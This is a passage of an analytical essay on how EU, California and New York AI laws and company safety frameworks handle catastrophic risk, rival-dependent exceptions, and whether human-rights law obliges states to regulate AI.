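Neither the European Union's AI Act nor the frontier AI laws in California and New York set a maximum acceptable chance of catastrophe. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) describes the EU's Act as imposing duties according to the level of risk and banning some systems outright. The bans, which cover uses such as certain kinds of social scoring, come closest to a fixed cap on risk. The Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A code of practice from July 2025 includes loss of control among these risks, but lets developers write their own criteria for acceptable risk.

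California's law, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that an AI model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Large developers have to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage such risks, but they again set the thresholds themselves. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025, which would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Courts often consider what people gain from a risk when judging whether it is unreasonable, so forgone benefits might have counted indirectly under this bill. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that made the law much more like California's.

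The main duties in these laws concern the danger a developer creates. A company can't avoid publishing a framework by showing that its model will cure a disease, and the laws don't require anyone to develop a cure faster. To that extent, the laws treat imposed risks and forgone benefits differently. But the duties are mostly to assess and disclose, so patients lose very little from this difference. The EU's Act also lets national authorities allow a high-risk system onto the market before it completes the usual checks, for exceptional reasons such as protecting people's lives and health.

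Exceptions for risks that exist anyway are more common. California's definition excludes dangers from information that people can already find in a similar form without an AI model. This is sensible, since a chatbot that repeats a chemistry textbook adds little risk. The EU's code lets developers do fewer checks on a model that is at least as safe as a suitable earlier one.

Some companies go further and take their rivals into account in their frameworks. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says it may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to check first that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to announce the change publicly. Under its February 2025 framework, Meta considers whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which excludes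 dangers that other tools already create. In the February 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic dropped an earlier commitment to pause when its safeguards fell behind, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued.

OpenAI's condition is close to Unruh's view that the constraint on doing harm weakens when an act raises nobody's risk. But the word "meaningfully" makes OpenAI's condition looser, since increases that each company considers negligible can add up to a serious one. Such clauses also let the least careful company lower the standard for the rest. A public authority could prevent this by applying the same rule to every company, which is a good reason not to rely on the companies' own frameworks.

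### A human right to regulation?

Druzin and colleagues argue that governments already have a legal duty to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. In their view, nobody knows how likely AI is to cause extinction, but experts generally agree that the risk is above zero. They argue that this uncertainty can't excuse inaction under the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law. They also argue that the right to life in human-rights law requires states to protect people as well as refrain from killing them.

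The weakest step is probably the one about the precautionary principle. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still dispute its exact content, and governments that accept it for pollution may not accept it for AI. The argument also supports some kind of regulation, but not a ban. A state might satisfy it with testing requirements and inspections.

This argument also doesn't depend on the asymmetry between doing and allowing harm, because a state that fails to protect people by restraining an AI company violates human-rights law even if it does no harm itself. But in 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee said that the duty to protect life extends to general conditions that threaten it, including widespread life-threatening diseases. Patients could therefore appeal to the same right to life if a halt to AI development left them to die of diseases that AI would have cured.

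The law gives a partial answer. Under the main treaty on economic and social rights, states may achieve the right to health progressively, within the resources they have. They have less latitude when they know a private party is endangering people's lives and they could reasonably prevent it. This difference may owe more to cost than to the distinction between imposed risks and forgone benefits, since forbidding a dangerous act is usually much cheaper than building a health service. This reason would be weaker if halting AI meant giving up enormous medical progress.

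The duty would also be hard to enforce for most of the people at risk. Many leading AI companies are American, and the United States has long maintained that its obligations under the main treaty protecting the right to life don't extend to people outside its territory. On that interpretation, a farmer in Kenya could use the treaty to demand protection from the Kenyan government but not from the United States, and the Kenyan government has no power to inspect a laboratory in San Francisco.
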